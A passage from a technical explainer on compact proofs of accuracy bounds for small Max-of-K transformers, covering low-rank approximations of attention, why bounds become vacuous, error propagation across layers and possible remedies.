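| Low-rank approximation, singular values only | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² |
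| Low-rank approximation, recursive trick ("quadratic QK") | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ |

The best low-rank version loses less than three percentage points. (An appendix lists 0.661 for what appears to be the same method.) For these models, however, it takes about twice as many operations as the exact table, because finding the components also takes operations and the vocabulary is only twice as large as the vector length.

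With a larger vocabulary, the approximation would save work on the scores, but a smaller share of the work on the whole proof. C still has to multiply out EVOU, which takes v²d steps, and Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid this. They think that handling EVOU in fewer steps would require a better understanding of how the model copies tokens.

The 0.284 for singular values alone is lower than the error bounds suggest. In the illustrative example, a singular-value bound of 10.7 requires a gap only one token larger than the max row-diff trick does, a loss of about six percentage points. A separate comparison in the paper suggests a bound of around 0.56 for an average model when singular values limit the error. The table entry may also omit the mean+diff trick, since the exact version without that trick reaches only 0.349. If so, comparing 0.675 with 0.284 greatly overstates what the max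 row-diff trick contributes.

The recursive version is a cleaner test of compounding. It uses the same models and the same kind of low-rank approximation of attention, but the bound falls to less than half of 0.675 because the proof limits the error more crudely.

### What the bound says about the interpretation

The rank-one approximation corresponds to the claim that the model's scores depend only on the size of the key token. This claim fits some models better than others. One measure of the fit is the ratio of EQKE's first singular value to its second, which averages 620 ± 130.

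Gross and colleagues plotted this ratio against the bound (as a share of true accuracy) for several kinds of low-rank proof. Models with a higher ratio tended to get a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. The trend was clearest for the strategy they label "svd", which limits the error by its largest singular value. The fitted line for that strategy is

bound / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

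with an R² of 0.41, so the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation between models. A ratio higher by 130, one standard deviation, goes with a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher.

Part of this relationship follows from how the strategy works. For the plain rank-one approximation, it subtracts √2 times the second singular value and then divides by √32, which takes a quarter of the second singular value off every margin. A model with a smaller second singular value therefore loses less. At the average of 13.1, the loss is 3.3, equivalent to a gap of between two and three tokens. The unexplained variation, which is over half of the total, is more informative because it must come from other things, such as how steeply the scores rise or how well the model copies.

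Gross and colleagues conclude that more faithful interpretations lead to tighter bounds. It is less safe to infer a poor interpretation from a loose bound, since the fall from 0.675 to 0.316 happened without any change in the claim about attention. We can use bounds to grade interpretations only if the method for limiting the error is equally good in each case.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs for this kind of grading. Its networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, for instance by composing two rearrangements of four or five objects. The paper turns its own interpretation and an earlier one into proofs about accuracy, on the principle that a more complete explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Its own interpretation does better by this standard. The comparison is more convincing than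 a single bound, but it still depends on whether the proof built from the earlier interpretation is as good as that interpretation allows.

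## When the guarantee becomes worthless, and what can be done

The sub-cubic proof counts a group of lists as correct if the score margin it can prove is greater than

ln[ c(B + s) / ((K − c)(D − s)) ]

where c of the K positions hold tokens other than the largest. If most groups fail this test, the accuracy bound falls towards zero, even for a model that is nearly always right. A group can fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

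### Telling the failures apart

| What goes wrong | Test | Would a wider margin help? |
|---|---|---|
| The side terms cancel the value lead | D ≤ s | No |
| The proven margin is zero or negative | γ ≤ 0 | Yes |
| The margin is positive but too small | γ is above 0 but below the required margin | Yes |
| The head spreads its weight by design | The tokens that the task needs have nearly equal scores | No, because there is no single target |

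It makes sense to compare D with s first, because the formula for the required margin has no meaning unless D is larger than s.

At a margin of zero, the largest number in a list of four may get only 25% of the attention if it occurs once. The group could then pass only if D − s were more than three times B + s, which is far from the case in these models. A zero or negative margin can mean that the model really attends to the wrong token, or that the proof's bound on the score error is too crude. For the Max-of-4 models, the usable bound that needs the least computation subtracts 17.2 from every margin. At the average slope of 1.236 per token, this makes the proven margin negative for any two numbers less than 14 apart, although the true margin is positive. Computing a few exact scores shows which explanation applies.

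In Max-of-K, the guarantee usually fails because the margin is positive but too small. Gross and colleagues report that, in the model they examine most closely, attending to the largest number favours the right answer by at least 7 over every wrong one for about 96% of lists. The logits from attending to a smaller number typically span about 43. These near-worst-case figures are less favourable than the D = 20 and B = 30 in the earlier examples. With D = 7, B = 43 and no side terms, a largest number that occurs once needs a margin of ln(3 × 43/7) ≈ 2.91, or a token gap of 3. Side terms of 5 raise this to 4.28, or a gap of 4. Gross and colleagues report that the gaps in their proofs are typically between 1 and 5.

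### When no margin is enough

If the value lead is 7, the group fails whenever the bound on the side terms is 7 or more, even if attention is perfect. The direct path is the main source of side terms. Its entries are small, but the printed algorithm uses the full range of a row, which is 8 if the row runs from −4 to 4.

One version of the proof uses a low-rank approximation of the direct path and bounds the remaining error using only singular values. Its average lower bound on accuracy is 3.38 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 lists. A program that always answered 63 would be right on over a million. With better methods for bounding the error, a low-rank approximation of the direct path gives a bound of 0.633 for the same models, so the models' direct path is not the cause of the low bound.

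The 57 lists are probably ones that repeat a single number, such as 50, 50, 50, 50. There are 64 of these, and attention cannot go wrong on them because every position holds the right token. The printed algorithm treats them separately, using the exact direct path instead of the crude bound, and adds one to the count for each that passes. Since the models fail to copy roughly the seven smallest tokens, about 57 should pass. This explanation also fits the variation between models, because the number of lists and the number of tokens a model fails to copy both vary by about one.

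The match doesn't settle the matter, because some other groups also contain only one list (50, 50, 50, 20 is an example). But those groups use the crude bound on the direct path, so they should fail along with the rest. The results for longer lists provide a further check:

| List length | Vocabulary | Bound | Lists certified | Lists that repeat one number | Share of inputs made up only of the uncertified tokens |
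|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 | 64 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 64 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 52 | 64 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 64 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 33 | 64 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 128 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 64 | 128 | 0.10% |

The last column assumes that the certified lists are the constant ones and that the models fail on the smallest tokens. In a longer list, a small number is less likely to be the largest, so training gives the model less reason to copy it. That would explain why fewer constant lists pass as the length grows from 4 to 10. (The third row comes from a version that also approximates the attention scores. Without that approximation, the average is too uncertain to convert into a number of lists.)

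The explanation fails for lists of twenty. The average bound there is about 10⁻⁴ of all lists, or some 10³² lists. The standard deviation is five or six times the average, so a few of those models must have passed much larger groups of lists.

### Heads that average instead of picking

Some tasks require a head to combine tokens. Suppose a network has to add two numbers modulo 64. Its input is the first number, the second number and an equals sign, and it answers at the equals sign. The answer depends equally on both numbers, so a network with one attention head has to read both, and giving them equal weight is a natural way to do that. With equal weights, whichever number a proof chooses as the target has a margin of about zero over the other. At least half the weight then leaks, so the guarantee is worthless even if the network never makes a mistake.

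Averaging is a standard operation in hand-designed transformers. *The Transformer Cookbook*, by Yang and colleagues, lists a head that outputs the mean of all the tokens it can see. The head works with softmax and with hard attention that splits its weight among ties, but the book does not list it for hard attention that picks a single position. Gross and colleagues planned to study a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition next, so compact proofs may soon have to handle averaging heads.

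For such a head, a proof can use equal weights as its simple model and show that softmax stays close to them. If no two of the n scores differ by more than δ, every weight lies between

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^δ) and 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ))

If the scores at three positions differ by at most δ = 0.1, each attention weight is between 31.1% and 35.6%. This argument works best when the scores are close together, which is when the margin argument fails.

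### What a second layer would face

The vectors that enter the attention layer of a Max-of-K model are exact because no earlier layer has changed them. In a deeper network, the leak in the first layer shifts the vectors that enter the second layer. This changes the second layer's scores, which can narrow its margin and let more weight leak.

To bound this effect, compare the real network with an ideal one in which every layer uses hard attention. Let η be the largest distance between a vector entering a layer and the corresponding vector in the ideal network, so η is 0 at the first layer. Write the score of two vectors x and y as x M yᵀ/√d, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Suppose M can stretch a vector by a factor of at most σ, and the ideal vectors have length at most R. Errors of length η in the query's vector and both keys' vectors then change the difference between two scores by at most

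2ση(2R + η)/√d

As long as η is no more than 1, this is at most Lη, where L = 2σ(2R + 1)/√d.

Two more numbers describe what the layer outputs. Let ν be the largest factor by which W_V W_O can stretch a vector, and let Δ be the largest distance between the output from attending to the target and the output from attending to any other token. If γ is the ideal network's margin at this layer, then

margin left = γ − Lη

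ε ≤ (n − 1)e^(−margin left) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−margin left))

next η ≤ (1 + ν)η + εΔ

The last line includes a 1 because a transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the old error carries over. The term νη is the old error after it passes through the value vectors, and εΔ is the new error from the leak. Feed-forward layers and normalisation would each add another factor.

As a made-up example, take n = 4, L = 10, ν = 1 and Δ = 5, with an ideal margin of 6 in every layer:

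| Layer | Error in its input, at most | Margin lost | Margin left | Leak at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 5.63 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 4.73 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 3.83 | 2.17 | 25.5% |
| 5 | 2.04 | More than 6 | None | No useful limit |

The first three layers look safe, but the margin is gone by the fifth. Raising the ideal margin to 8 delays this until the eighth layer. A wider margin can only delay the loss, because with ν = 1 the old error can double at every layer. A step that rounds each value back to its exact value, like the function that restores zeros and ones in hand-built transformers, would reset η to 0.

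The published Max-of-K proofs cover only one layer. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* follows leaked attention weight into a second attention layer, but in a model whose parameters are set by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* passes error bounds between the layers of a trained model, using general stretching factors instead of score margins.

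### Remedies that leave the model alone

The simplest remedy is to discard the close cases, as the token gap does. Gross and colleagues estimate that this leaves out about 6.9% of lists for their main model. It also requires finding good gaps, and their straightforward search takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they expect it would be easy to speed up. The search doesn't count towards the proof's length, but for a large model a short proof is little use if finding it takes too much computation.

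A proof could instead run the model on the close cases. In 6.1% of lists of four, the nearest smaller number is one below the largest, so this would still take about a sixteenth of the brute-force computation. For lists of twenty, the share is 27%. The proof therefore has to group the hard cases as well. The cubic proof, which runs softmax with each possible third token, raises the bound from 0.702 to 0.953 but takes about 16 times as many operations.

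Gross and colleagues also sketch, but have not implemented, a method that needs less computation. It would build tables with one entry for each pair of tokens. One table would record the most harm that smaller tokens can do, separately for tokens inside and outside the gap. Another would record how much more attention each token receives than the one below it. Combining the tables could certify some lists that the current proof discards, without checking every set of three tokens.

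Keeping two candidates is another option, following the near-tie lemma. Suppose the list contains one 42 and one 41, and the other two numbers are at least 4 below the 42. At the average slope and without positional terms, the 42 gets at least 76.6% of the weight. With the earlier figures of D = 20, B = 30 and s = 5, the best wrong answer leads by at most

5 − 0.766 × 20 + 0.234 × 30 ≈ −3.3

so the model is correct. The ordinary calculation at a gap of 1 would allow for three 41s, and the group would fail.

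Of the 1,000,188 lists that the proof had to leave out in that example, 885,720 have this form. Certifying them would raise the guaranteed accuracy from 94% to about 99.3%. It would add only about one case for each pair of largest token and query token, because the runner-up is always one below the largest.

The same calculation fails with the harsher figures D = 7 and B = 43, even without side terms. The proof would then have to use the 41's actual row in EVOU instead of the worst row of any smaller token. It could add the effects of the 41 and the 42 on each wrong answer before taking the maximum. Doing this for every neighbouring pair takes about 64 × 64 steps, well within the sub-cubic limit.

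None of these methods helps when the side terms exceed the value lead. That case requires a tighter bound on the direct path, such as the one from the mean+diff trick.

### Remedies that change the model

Someone who designs a transformer can choose its weights to make the margin as wide as needed. Yang and colleagues let the constructions in *The Transformer Cookbook* depend on the maximum input length, provided the dependence is stated. They also break ties by adding a small position-dependent bonus to each score, and amplify weak signals with layer normalisation.

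A proof about a trained model can't rely on multiplying the scores by 3, because that produces a different model. At a distance of 1, the average margin would rise from 1.24 to 3.71, and the limit on the leak would fall from 46.6% to 6.9%. But the theorem would be about the new model, and the original could still make mistakes that the new one does not.

Multiplying W_Q by 3 may be acceptable to a developer willing to deploy the modified model. The change is easy to make in Max-of-K because it affects only the scores. But it also triples the positional terms and any error from approximating the scores, and in a larger network it could damage heads that work by averaging.

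Training can widen the margins more selectively. A developer could add a penalty whenever the margin is too small for the proof, or train the model to shrink the parts that the explanation leaves out. Ordinary training widens the margin less once the right answer scores well above the others, so there may be room to widen it further with little loss of accuracy. The proof would still have to compute the margins after training, because a penalty does not guarantee that they are wide enough on every input.

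If a developer trains a model to fit the explanation used in the proof, a tight bound is good evidence about that model, but it doesn't show that people can explain models that nobody trained to be easy to explain.

### Typical-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case substitution with a typical-case estimate, and point to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The idea is to assume that quantities are unrelated, and to revise the estimate if one finds a reason to think otherwise.

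Treating the four remainder matrices as random noise would give a much closer estimate of the error in the attention scores. The estimated largest row difference would be about 1.31, compared with the actual 1.85 and the low-compute recursive bound of 97.06.

The estimate would be too low by about four times the standard deviation of the random results. The difference is only about 0.1 in score margin, so it would rarely matter here, but the estimate doesn't rule out an error ten times larger on the next model. Gross and colleagues find that the actual figure averages 1.99 across their models, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so it varies much more between models than random noise would suggest.

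A typical-case estimate should also be compared with ordinary testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model whose true accuracy is 99% or lower has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 99.9% of 100,000 random lists right. Testing is therefore hard to improve on for measuring average accuracy when inputs are easy to sample. Estimates based on the weights would be more valuable for failures too rare to show up in a sample, but independence assumptions are also harder to check for those failures.

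### What does a vacuous bound tell us about a model?

Gross and colleagues offer two explanations for vacuous bounds. The first is that people do not yet understand the model well enough. They write that the difficulties in proofs "are in fact challenges in understanding networks", and expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. The second is that the model contains noise with no short description, so even a perfect interpreter could not write a short proof that the noise is harmless.

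The direct path is the best evidence that a weak bound can come from a lack of understanding. Better use of the model's structure, such as the bias towards larger answers that the query tokens share, raised the bound from 57 lists to 63% of all lists. Anyone who saw only the first bound might have concluded that the direct path was too noisy for a short proof. A better understanding of copying may likewise shorten that part of the proof, which Gross and colleagues could not do.

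The case for noise is strongest for the attention scores. If every entry of the four remainder matrices were replaced with a random number of the same typical size, the Frobenius norms would hardly change, so the bound that takes the least compute would still be in the thousands. These random matrices would contain no mechanism to discover, so a vacuous bound on them could not be a sign that someone had missed one. Other matrices with the same norms have errors that do add up, so no valid proof that uses only the norms can rule out that case.

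Noise with no short description can still have a fairly short proof that it is small. For example, the singular-value bound of 10.7 on the row differences is good enough to be useful. So the vacuous bound comes partly from the limit on computation, and a slightly longer proof can avoid it.

Gross and colleagues find that among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful interpretation tends to give a tighter bound. Across all their proofs, however, those that use more understanding have looser bounds, because they are also much shorter. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. A very short proof can therefore have a poor bound even if the interpretation behind it is good. They add that unless a model can be compressed without loss, a shorter description will leave something out, however well people understand the model.

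Running the same proof on a copy of the model with random numbers in place of the unexplained parts would help show why a bound is vacuous. If the copy is still accurate but its bound is just as bad, the problem is the method for limiting the noise. If the copy gives many more wrong answers, the interpretation has missed something the model uses.
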